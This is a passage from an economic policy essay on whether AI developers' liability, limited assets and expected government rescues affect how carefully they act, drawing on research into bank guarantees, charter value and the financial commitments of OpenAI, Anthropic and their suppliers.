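When a company fails, its owners can lose its future profits as well as the assets it has today. Economists who study banks use the term "charter value" for the future profits that a bank's licence makes possible. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain the record of American deposit insurance. The insurance charged a fixed rate, so a bank did not pay more for taking more risk. That should have encouraged recklessness, yet the system worked remarkably well for most of its first fifty years, and serious problems began only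 in the early 1980s. Keeley argues that growing competition had made charters less valuable, so banks, with less to lose, made riskier investments and kept less capital to absorb losses.

By this reasoning, a highly valued AI developer should be fairly careful. Much of its value is profits it has not yet earned. Its owners would lose those profits in a bankruptcy, but a court could not sell them to compensate victims. Liability could therefore give the owners a strong incentive to be careful while leaving most victims unpaid. A rescue that let the owners keep their shares would weaken that incentive by protecting the future profits too.

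However, an AI developer may owe its high value to the risks it takes, such as releasing powerful models before its competitors do. The effect of competition is also disputed. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which competition can lead banks to make safer loans, because lower profits bring them closer to failure. Even in that model, competition makes banks more likely to fail, because lower profits increase the risk of failure more than safer loans reduce it.

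Trout draws on work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who distinguish between companies that mainly fear ruinous damages and companies that mainly fear poor profits. The first group may take more care than is best for society. The second takes less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would predict, because spending on safety brings these companies closer to running out of money. Trout puts many AI start-ups in the second group, because they lose a lot of money and their investors may leave if growth stalls. Trout also cites studies of other industries that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies in financial trouble.

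Care also costs a developer sales when it delays a release. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, argues that developers must earn their money in the few months after a model's release, before competitors catch up, so "every week of delay" shortens that period (quoted in Willison 2026). If each dollar the company in the example spent on care also cost it a dollar in lost sales, it would cut that spending from $2.3 billion to $1.6 billion, the same cut it would make if it had a 50% chance of rescue. A developer that skips safety tests may therefore be responding to competition rather than expecting a bailout.

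### What managers want

The people who decide how much testing to do may not care mainly about the owners' money. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI, would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout therefore suspects that the model leaves out a lot.

The risk of catastrophe should make managers more careful even if they expect a rescue. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10–25%. Someone who believes that has a reason for caution that no bailout could remove, because the government could not compensate anyone for the end of civilization.

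But the same belief can be a reason to hurry. If managers think the first company to build extremely powerful AI will shape the future, and trust themselves more than their competitors, they may decide that slowing down is more dangerous. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the founders of both companies feared what others would do with AI and said they themselves could be trusted to develop it for humanity's benefit. Schneier and Sanders think market incentives have since taken priority at both companies.

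Trout cites news reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing their models. If the reports are right, those developers took less care than they should have. But the reports don't show that any of them were counting on a rescue.

### When no company could pay

Several writers think that liability fails for the worst catastrophes, with or without a government rescue. Ball imagines a criminal using an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic, then worth about $800 billion, would be bankrupt long before it had paid in full. Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to prevent such catastrophes if doing so is costly now.

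Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, replies that the incentive is too small but far from zero. Baker assumes that the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance and that a $400 billion claim would be enough to bankrupt the company. In Baker's model, the company spends $13.3 million on prevention, but $35.2 million would be best for society. The $13.3 million figure may understate the incentive, because the owners of an $800 billion company lose all $800 billion if it goes bankrupt, even if the claim was smaller. If the model counted that full loss, the company would spend about $19 million.

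A rescue could remove the threat of bankruptcy, which still gives owners a reason to be careful even though Ball is right that it stops growing once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company. In the worked example, limited assets raise the risk of an accident from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a 90% chance of rescue raises it to 5%. So even when a company could never pay for all the harm, whether its owners expect a rescue matters a great deal.

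Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil still wants liability to be the main way of governing AI (*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, 2024). Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that a company can afford to pay for, but acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that this would not work if the catastrophe came without warning.

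### Could they pay $20 billion?

Trout reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2025, partly by considering a much smaller disaster. Trout asked whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each was highly profitable and had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars.

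Trout was less sure that OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $300 billion and $60 billion, could pay the $20 billion. Both were losing money, and most of their value was in algorithms, brands and staff, which are hard to turn into cash for victims. They might have raised the money from investors, unless the accident scared them away. Trout had earlier described AI as an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and was surprised to conclude that other problems, such as the race between developers, probably mattered more.

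The two start-ups are now much richer. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, about sixteen times Trout's figure, according to *Tokenmaxxing*, from the newsletter no01. Schneier and Sanders report that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed in June to go public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. The largest cloud companies also plan to spend more than before. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the five biggest were on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI, fifty times the liability in Trout's test.

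By late 2026, a $20 billion judgment would probably not bankrupt either start-up. But a developer with a high valuation may not have the cash to pay. It may have already committed the money it raised to chips and data centres, and a serious accident could cause its value to collapse just when it needed to raise more.

Trout's conclusion is compatible with Weil's and Ball's because they consider disasters of very different sizes. After a $20 billion accident, a large developer could pay without a rescue, so the main threats to its incentive to be careful would be a liability shield or lenient officials. After a $5 trillion accident, every developer would need a rescue. Many disasters fall in between. Hurricane Katrina, for example, did an estimated $125 billion of damage, according to Lawfare, more than six times the amount in Trout's test.

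Higher valuations don't necessarily make developers more careful. A more valuable company has more to lose, but its failure may also hurt more people, which makes a rescue more likely. Suppose the company in the worked example were worth $965 billion and its owners expected an 80% chance of rescue. They would have about $193 billion at stake, slightly less than the owners of a $200 billion company that nobody would save.

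## How much depends on one developer's survival

Sacks expects other companies to take a failed developer's place. Regulators making a similar judgment about banks look mainly at a bank's size, its financial ties to other firms, how easily customers could replace its services, and how complex it is. Size alone is a poor guide, because a large bank with simple finances and many competitors might be easier to close than a smaller one that half the country's shops need to process card payments. The same criteria are useful for OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither has a rich parent company to pay its bills.

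### OpenAI

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on computing, and by July its figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It also expected to burn through $278 billion in cash. Investors and lenders would have to provide that money, so OpenAI could fail simply because they lost patience.

Contracts are harder to abandon than plans, and OpenAI has signed $730.4 billion worth for computing power, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The newsletter's tally counts each contract at its maximum value. About three-quarters of the money would go to Oracle and Microsoft.

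Oracle has the most to lose if OpenAI fails, because it expects about $300 billion from OpenAI and has to build the data centres first. In November 2026 Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding it needed for the contract, including credit from suppliers. The last step was a $20 billion fundraising, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). Oracle is therefore less likely to run out of money halfway through construction. But if OpenAI stopped paying after the data centres were finished, Oracle would already have spent the money to build them.

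Smaller suppliers have fewer other resources to rely on if a developer fails. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Adding It Up* (2026) that the AI labs' commitments involving Nscale, a data-centre company, were 3,133 times its yearly revenue.

News about OpenAI may already move its suppliers' share prices. On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's sales were running at almost $50 billion a year. Investors had been circulating a figure of about $70 billion, which they had adjusted to match the way Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies. On the day of the report, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, fell 8%, Oracle's fell 6% and Nvidia's 3%. Cape Fear Advisors cautions that the order of events doesn't prove the report caused the falls. If it did, a missed payment by OpenAI would presumably do far more damage than a difference in how sales are counted.

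OpenAI's finances are also hard to assess from outside. It has published no securities filing, so AIStockWire reconstructed its contracts largely from what suppliers disclosed, and found no cancellation terms for most of them. If OpenAI's creditors had only a weekend to work out how much they would lose from its failure, as Lehman's did in 2008, they would have to guess at much of it.

### Anthropic

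Anthropic's finances are easier to examine because it has filed to sell shares to the public. Its amended filing of November 10 lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That total isn't comparable to AIStockWire's smaller figure for OpenAI, which counts only signed computing contracts. By that measure, Anthropic has $671.5 billion of obligations.

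These obligations are nearly as large as AIG's assets were in 2008, but they come due much more slowly than a bank's debts can. A bank like Continental Illinois can fail within days because its lenders can demand their money back. Anthropic's suppliers can't demand payment in 2026 for computers that it will use in 2040. The company owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and about half the total by the end of 2030. It could still run short of money, since the first year's payments exceed the $65 billion it raised from investors in 2026. But the shortfall would probably build up over months, which would give officials and creditors time to prepare.

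Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. But Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity, so if it failed next year, the three would mostly lose sales they had expected, plus whatever they had spent preparing for them. All three are very rich and have other customers for their computers.

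Adding up the face value of all Anthropic's contracts exaggerates what its failure would change, because suppliers could lose some of that income without a bankruptcy. AIStockWire classifies about two-thirds of the contracts' total value as non-cancelable, though Anthropic can end some of those contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them. Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

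Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like. This is reassuring for customers, because it makes Anthropic easier to replace, but alarming for its creditors, because its revenue could disappear while its bills stayed the same.

### When the tenant stops paying

TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has signed a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts of capacity at a campus in Kentucky. Cape Fear Advisors lists the lease among Anthropic's commitments. Leases like this help data-centre companies borrow, because lenders can see where the repayments will come from.

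Suppose the owner of a data centre expects $500 million a year in rent from an AI developer and has to pay its lenders $400 million a year. The developer goes bankrupt and stops paying. The owner looks for another tenant, but the market is weak and many other data centres have lost tenants too. The best offer is $300 million a year, which leaves the owner $100 million a year short of its loan payments. Once its savings are gone, it defaults, and the lenders take over a building worth less than the loan.

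In Kentucky, though, Google backs Anthropic's leases. According to *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026), this backing can also give Google rights to the computing capacity. So if Anthropic stopped paying, Google might take over the rent and use the computers itself, and the lenders would be safe as long as Google could pay.

A second arrangement would leave some lenders exposed to losses. A company set up for the purpose bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece this together from four other companies' filings. In June, when the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were still selling the debt to investors, the plan was for Broadcom to make up the difference if the chips resold for less than an agreed amount, according to Augment's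 *Anthropic's S-1*.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted at the start of the lease and the chips sold for only $15 billion. If the guaranteed lenders were paid first, they would get the $15 billion plus $14 billion from Broadcom. The other investors would lose their entire $6 billion. In this example, the guarantee moves most of the loss from the lenders to a company that can probably afford it. But such guarantees protect lenders only to the extent that the guarantors can pay, and a few large technology companies have now given a great many of them.

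In November 2026, the Federal Reserve counted these promises for the first time, at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Together they had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, including guarantees of resale values and contracts under which they must pay for what they ordered even if they don't use it. None of this counts as debt on their balance sheets. The Fed warns against comparing the total directly with debt, because many of the payments are years away and some of the guarantees may never cost anything.

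High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier parts of the data-centre debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion at stake in AI finance more broadly, spread across large technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities. Most of those borrowers could still repay if OpenAI or Anthropic alone failed. The Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

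### The financial authorities' warnings

The International Monetary Fund has described how one AI company's trouble could spread through circular deals, in which one AI company invests in another that promises to buy its products. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reviews 14 of these deals, which involved about $300 billion of shares and $650 billion of debt in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a company that received such an investment ran into trouble, the value of its investors' stakes and their expected sales would both fall, leaving the investors' lenders with less security for their loans.

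The Bank of England reached a similar conclusion in November. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to another. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the main countries' financial authorities, met the same month and warned that AI companies might struggle to repay their debts or default if revenue or valuations disappoint, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

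Investors share these concerns. When the New York Fed surveyed 23 market contacts in September and October, 87% named AI among the main threats to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. The sample is small, and some respondents may have been thinking of cyberattacks rather than debt.

These warnings are mostly about the whole industry disappointing its backers. They support Warren's view that the AI boom has become a danger to the financial system, but give less support to the idea that any single developer has. If the danger comes from a general loss of faith in AI, sparing one company a lawsuit would do little to prevent it.

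Markets also had a partial test in one week in November 2026, when companies listed on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value, several times what either OpenAI or Anthropic was worth, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Prices later recovered in part. The Bank of England found that the damage to other markets was limited, although it thinks a worse shock could force investors to sell government bonds as well. But the test was easy in one important respect, because shareholders who lose money on paper don't owe anyone anything, whereas a developer that stops paying rent leaves its landlord with a debt.

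The wider economy would suffer if AI companies stopped building. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that building data centres, power systems and chips will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That averages 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on its railway, highway or telecommunications booms. If a loss of confidence cut this spending by a third, demand would fall by about 1.2% of GDP, although part of that fall would hit foreign chip makers rather than American workers.

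OpenAI's signed contracts equal about 7% of the $10.3 trillion, and Anthropic's slightly less. The comparison is rough, because the contracts also pay for running the computers and some last beyond 2032. But it suggests that losing one developer's orders would be painful but not disastrous, unless investors decided that other developers would fail too.

### Replacing the service

People who use a developer's models can do without the developer if they still have the model or another one that does the job. Some of them do important work. *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Wee, 2026) reports that about half of the National Health Service's trusts in England have AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays, and that 86% of British financial firms told regulators they use AI. These figures show how widely AI has spread, but not how many hospitals or banks depend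 on one developer. An X-ray tool may have no connection to OpenAI, and a bank that uses AI to detect fraud may have a second system ready.

How quickly customers can switch developers depends on what they use the model for. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails could move to a competitor in minutes. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud would have to test the new model on its own cases, rewrite the instructions it had tuned for the old one, and find out which mistakes the new one makes. That could take months, even if the new model were better.

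In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to do without Anthropic after a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and also to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production. He pointed out that the department was contradicting itself by treating Anthropic as a danger and its model as essential.

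President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, so finding another supplier was quick, but officials expected that moving the work over could take six months. That estimate is untested because Anthropic sued and a federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March.

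The dispute supports Sacks on the main point, since even the military thought it could replace a leading developer. But the department chose when to switch, and Anthropic was still in business and able to keep the old system running. If a developer collapsed suddenly, users might not have six months to switch.

Another company could avoid that gap by running the same model. A trained model is a set of files, which engineers can copy to any suitable computers. Cloud companies already sell access to Anthropic's models, so they have most of the equipment and experience needed to keep the service going if Anthropic closed. They would also need the legal right to do so, and someone would have to pay for it. Wee notes that whether a service continues may depend on lenders, investors and operators who have no contract with its users. A lender that took over a failed developer's chips might earn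 more by leasing them to a competitor than by keeping a hospital's model running.

A shortage of computers could be another constraint. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, hundreds of millions of people might turn to its competitors at once, and the competitors might not have enough computers to serve them. But OpenAI's old data centres would still be there, and the competitors could rent them from Oracle and Microsoft, which would badly want new tenants. Writing the contracts and adapting models to unfamiliar chips would take weeks, during which some customers would have slow service or none.

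Keeping the same model running after a safety failure might be a mistake. If it had helped criminals attack hospitals, moving it from OpenAI's control to Microsoft's would keep the service running but leave the danger in place. Customers would immediately need a different model. A flaw common to several models would be worse, because switching wouldn't help. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has urged financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once through shared technology, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). Firms that took this advice would have a tested alternative before they needed one, and officials would have less reason to keep a dangerous model online.

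### A developer with a rich parent

Google DeepMind is in a very different position because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet earns large profits from advertising and other businesses, so it could cover losses on DeepMind's models for years or reduce spending gradually. DeepMind also runs its models largely on Google's own computers, so fewer outside computing providers depend on its payments.

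A rich parent company makes an AI developer's ordinary bankruptcy much less likely. But a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt Alphabet would threaten the search engine, email and phone software that billions of people use, and the cloud services that many businesses run on, as well as its AI models. Officials who could comfortably let Anthropic go bankrupt might find it very hard to let a court judgment bankrupt Alphabet, even if the two companies had caused the same harm.

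Alphabet also supplies Anthropic and backs its Kentucky leases. These ties make Anthropic's failure less dangerous, because some of the losses would fall on Alphabet, which can bear them. They also give Alphabet a strong interest in Anthropic's survival, and Alphabet has more money and influence to lobby for it than a group of small landlords would.

### What would be hard to lose

Losing the company itself may do less harm than losing its models, staff or computers. If OpenAI or Anthropic went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose their money, but a court could sell its models to a new owner. Other companies could hire its staff and rent the computers it had used.

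Users would find it harder to lose a particular model, at least for the first few months. Officials could protect them by paying someone to keep the model running until they had switched to another. This would cost far less than rescuing the developer and would not require dropping any claims against it, but officials would have to be sure the model was safe enough to run.

Investors' confidence would be the hardest to replace. Lenders who lost money on one developer's data centres might refuse to finance the next developer's, even if its models were safe and its customers loyal. A government worried about that could support the lenders or the construction projects directly, but it might be tempted to protect the developer instead, because that would be quicker than finding out who had lent to whom. Lichtenberg reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has warned that in AI finance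 "it is hard to know where risk resides". Officials who don't know where the losses would end up may be afraid to let any large developer fail, including one that could have failed without wider harm.

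## What bank guarantees did to borrowing costs and risk-taking

An implicit guarantee is the unwritten expectation that a government would rescue a company, and a funding-cost subsidy is the interest the company saves because of that expectation. Economists have spent decades trying to measure this subsidy for banks, and some of their methods would also work for AI developers.

Big banks' low borrowing costs don't by themselves show that investors expect a rescue, because that expectation is hard to separate from the ordinary advantages of size. A big bank may deserve a lower rate because it lends to many kinds of customer, or because investors can easily sell its bonds.

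### Measuring an implicit guarantee

In 1984, the year Continental Illinois was rescued, the Comptroller of the Currency announced that some banks were too big to fail and that the government would protect all their depositors. In *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, O'Hara and Shaw (1990) compared how bank shares moved on the news with how they would normally have moved. Shares in the eleven banks thought to be covered gained value, while shares in banks left off the list lost value. General good news about banking would have helped both groups, so it can't explain the difference. Investors also reacted to the policy as the Wall Street Journal described it, which was not quite what the Comptroller had meant. This supports Leicht's view that the mere impression of government backing is worth money.

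*The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) examined what lenders expect, using American bonds traded between 1990 and 2012 and issued by more than 300 financial companies and about 1,000 other companies. It compared the bonds' credit spreads, the extra interest each bond pays over a US government bond of the same length. After adjusting for risk and other differences, it found that the largest tenth of financial companies paid about 32 basis points (0.32 percentage points) less than smaller ones, which would save $32 million a year on $10 billion of bonds.

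They also tested whether lenders cared how risky a company was. Their main measure was roughly how far the value of a company's assets could fall before it no longer covered the debts, compared with how much that value usually moves. When a financial company became safer by a standard amount, its spread fell by 105 basis points if it was mid-sized but by only 21 if it was among the largest. Outside finance the figures were 56 and 49, so lenders don't treat large companies in general this way. Lenders to the biggest financial companies seem to have worried much less about risk because they expected someone else to bear the loss.

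Acharya and colleagues also checked their findings against events in the 2008 financial crisis. After Lehman collapsed, spreads rose more for large financial companies than for small ones, and lenders to the large ones began to give more weight to risk. The rescue of Bear Stearns, another investment bank, and the later bailout programmes had the opposite effect.

Another approach uses credit ratings. Fitch gives a bank an overall grade, a separate grade for its own financial strength, and an estimate of how likely it is to get outside help. *Quantifying Structural Subsidy Values for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (Ueda and Weder di Mauro, 2012) uses these ratings for 895 banks to work out how much expected government support raised the overall grade. In major countries, it added between 1.8 and 3.4 steps at the end of 2007 and between 2.5 and 4.2 at the end of 2009. The paper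 estimates that this saved banks about 60 basis points of interest before the worst of the crisis and 80 after it.

This method can capture support that lenders already expected before a crisis, whereas a study of prices around an announcement captures only the change in expected support. But a rating is an agency's opinion, and agencies badly misjudged mortgage-related debt before 2008. Ueda and Weder di Mauro answer that the agency doesn't have to be right, as long as investors use its ratings when they set prices. Acharya and colleagues found some evidence for this, since ratings that took outside help into account affected spreads and ratings that ignored it did not.

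One method uses options that pay out when share prices fall, and so insure against a crash. An investor can insure bank shares one bank at a time or buy a single option on an index of the whole sector. The separate options cost more because they also pay out when one bank collapses and the others do well. But if banks tend to crash together, the separate options have little extra value, and the price gap should shrink.

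Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, compared the cost of insuring bank shares individually against a crash with the cost of insuring the sector as a whole. The gap between the two should narrow when bank shares move together more closely. During the crisis they moved together much more closely, yet the gap grew to 12.4 cents per dollar insured in March 2009, after never exceeding 3.3 cents between 2003 and 2007. They argue that investors expected the government to stop the whole sector from collapsing, even though it might let any one bank fail, and that this made insurance on the whole sector unusually cheap.

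The gap widened by 31% on average in the five days after official announcements that made a rescue more likely, and narrowed by 38% after announcements that made one less likely. Kelly and colleagues estimate that the expected rescue was worth an average of $282 billion to shareholders, though they call the figure approximate. This suggests that bailouts help shareholders as well as lenders, since aid meant to protect a bank's creditors may arrive before its shareholders have lost everything.

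The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (IMF, 2014) compared three methods of estimating how much banks saved on interest. The table gives the estimated saving and what it was worth to the largest banks.

| | Saving in 2013 (basis points) | Value to the largest banks, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 25–60 | $25–110 billion |
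| United Kingdom | 20–60 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 60–90 | $90–300 billion |

Economists have shown fairly convincingly that large banks received a subsidy during the crisis, but they have not established how big it was, since the highest American estimate is more than four times the lowest.

### Did the subsidy disappear?

Three months after the IMF published its estimates, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public spending for Congress, reached a less certain conclusion in *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014). GAO built 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013 to compare borrowing costs for banks with $1 trillion and $10 billion in assets. In 2008 and 2009, all 42 models showed lower costs for the larger banks. From 2011 to 2013, more than half showed higher costs for them.

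One possible reason is that the banks had become safer. A guarantee is worth little to lenders who don't expect the bank to fail. When the GAO assumed that banks in 2010–2013 were as risky as they had been in the crisis, its analysis suggested that large banks might still have borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones. So a small subsidy when banks are safe doesn't prove that lenders have stopped expecting a rescue.

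Later studies try to separate the chance that a bank fails from the chance that the government then rescues it. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimated both from the market prices and accounts of six large American banks. Before the crisis, prices implied only about a 5% chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). That chance later rose to between 10% and 20%, but investors still put the chance of a rescue at roughly 87% on average.

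Yet Berndt and colleagues found that the banks' cost of borrowing from large investors rose by about 170%, after allowing for the risk of insolvency. A modest change in expectations can have such a large effect when lenders start out nearly certain of a rescue. Suppose that creditors of a failed bank would lose half their money without a rescue. If they think a rescue is 95% likely, they expect to lose 2.5 cents per dollar when the bank fails. If they think it is 87% likely, they expect to lose 6.5 cents, which is 160% more.

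Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. American banks' credit spreads rose by 34 basis points after 2010, although share options implied that the banks were no more likely to fail. Falasconi estimates that lower expectations of a rescue added 28 points and weaker business conditions added 18, while tighter rules on how much capital banks must hold subtracted about 12.

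Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) extended their bond study to 2020 and also found a change. After 2012, lenders no longer paid less attention to risk at large financial companies than at small ones. In the 2016 version, they had found no sign that investors changed their minds when Congress passed its main banking reform in 2010, so the effect may have come only as regulators put the law into practice. *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations* (2017) is slightly less encouraging, reporting that expectations of a rescue peaked after Lehman's failure and then fell only to their pre-crisis level.

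Bernanke doubted that markets would believe a promise of no more rescues. The record since 2010 suggests that they can come to believe it partly, but Congress had also given regulators legal power to impose losses on a failing bank's creditors. When Sacks ruled out a bailout for AI, no such law backed his statement.

### Did guarantees make banks take more risk?

A subsidy could be unfair to taxpayers and smaller competitors without making anyone reckless. A guarantee could encourage risk-taking by reassuring lenders. But it could also lower a bank's borrowing costs and so add to its future profits, which Keeley argued give a bank a reason to be careful.

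It is hard to tell from ordinary data which effect is larger, because governments usually give guarantees during a crisis, when banks are changing their behaviour for many other reasons. Germany is a better test because its local savings banks lost a guarantee in calmer times. Commercial banks had complained that the guarantee gave the savings banks an unfair advantage. After a lawsuit, the European Union ordered Germany in July 2001 to phase out the guarantee.

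*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) tracks the savings banks and their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. The average borrower's financial health score rose by 7.5%, and the average loan shrank by 17.2%. The remaining borrowers paid 46 basis points more interest, even though they were safer.

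Nothing reckless the banks had done caused them to lose the guarantee, which makes the ruling a useful experiment. Gropp and colleagues also checked German banks that had never had the guarantee. These banks didn't become more cautious, and their borrowers became somewhat riskier as Germany went into recession. The savings banks that had gained most from the guarantee changed most. They were also small, averaging about €1.8 billion in assets, so lenders had little reason to think the government would save them without the guarantee.

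However, in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, Körner and Schnabel (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same ruling: the savings banks took more risk after it. They argue that the banks' borrowing costs rose because of their ties to the Landesbanken, large regional state banks that had also lost their guarantees, and not because lenders had started to watch the savings banks more closely. In their account, the higher costs reduced the savings banks' future profits, which gave them less reason to be careful.

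The Landesbanken also became less cautious. Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2011), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, compared them with private banks that had no guarantee. According to the study's 2014 version, the Landesbanken, especially those that stood to lose the most future profit, lent to riskier borrowers after 2001. They also became more involved in the global market for short-term debt backed by loans and other assets.

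This may be partly because the Landesbanken could issue guaranteed bonds until 2005, so for four years they could still borrow on the government's credit while their own prospects got worse. A government withdrawing support from an AI developer might want to avoid a long period in which the company could still borrow under the old terms.

The disagreement between the two studies of savings banks is harder to explain. Gropp and colleagues' result is hard to dismiss because they have detailed evidence on borrowers and a sensible comparison group. But the studies differ on which of the two effects was larger, and neither answer would necessarily apply to another industry.

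*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) estimates each bank's chance of a rescue partly from regional politics. Simply comparing rescued banks with the rest wouldn't show whether expecting a rescue leads to more risk-taking, because a bank has to be in trouble before anyone rescues it. If politics makes a rescue more likely in one region than another, but doesn't otherwise affect how banks lend, then any extra risk in the first region probably comes from the expected rescue.

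A study of German banks between 1995 and 2006 found that when the expected chance of a rescue rose by two standard deviations, from well below average to well above it, the chance that a bank got into serious trouble rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. To attribute this increase to expected rescues, the study assumes that regional politics affects risk only through rescues. This may not hold, because a politician who wants to save a local bank may also want it to lend to local businesses. The rescues were also funded by the insurance funds of banking associations rather than directly by taxpayers, though the incentive should be similar.

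An earlier version, Dam and Koetter (2011), *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, also examined whether supervisors could reduce the extra risk that banks took because they expected a rescue. Measures aimed directly at managers, such as dismissing them, reduced it, and penalties did so to a lesser extent. Warnings and restrictions on a bank's business had no such effect. Trout doubts that the heads of AI companies think mainly about their owners' money, so measures that threaten these executives' own jobs may also be more effective at AI companies.

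A guarantee can also change how other companies behave. Hakenes and Schnabel (2006), in *The impact of state guarantees on banks’ risk-taking*, argue that protected banks don't necessarily take more risk but that their competitors do. Presumably the protected banks' cheap funding lets them offer better terms, which reduces their competitors' profits. *Bailouts And Moral Hazard*, a study of 781 banks in 90 countries, found that banks borrowed more and made riskier investments if they or their competitors could expect help. If lenders thought the government would save OpenAI but not xAI, the greater danger might be at xAI, which would have to compete with a company that could borrow more cheaply.

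### From risky loans to accidents

The bank studies measured risky lending and borrowing, not accidents, so they can't show that a guarantee would make an AI developer less careful about safety.

A guarantee might even make a developer safer, because lower borrowing costs can leave more money for precautions. Ueda and Weder di Mauro estimated that guarantees saved banks 60 basis points in 2007. A developer that owed $100 billion and saved the same amount would have an extra $600 million a year, which could pay for a lot of testing.

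Evidence from other industries suggests that a company's finances affect its safety. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 large American airlines over the period 1957 to 1986 and found that those with higher profit margins generally had fewer accidents, especially among the smaller airlines. That alone doesn't show that a shortage of money caused the accidents, because good managers might make an airline both safer and more profitable.

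Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw come closer to showing a cause in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They found that workers suffered more injuries at companies with more debt. Injuries also rose after a sudden drop in a company's cash flow and fell after a sudden increase. Good management is less likely to explain changes that follow an unexpected gain or loss of cash.

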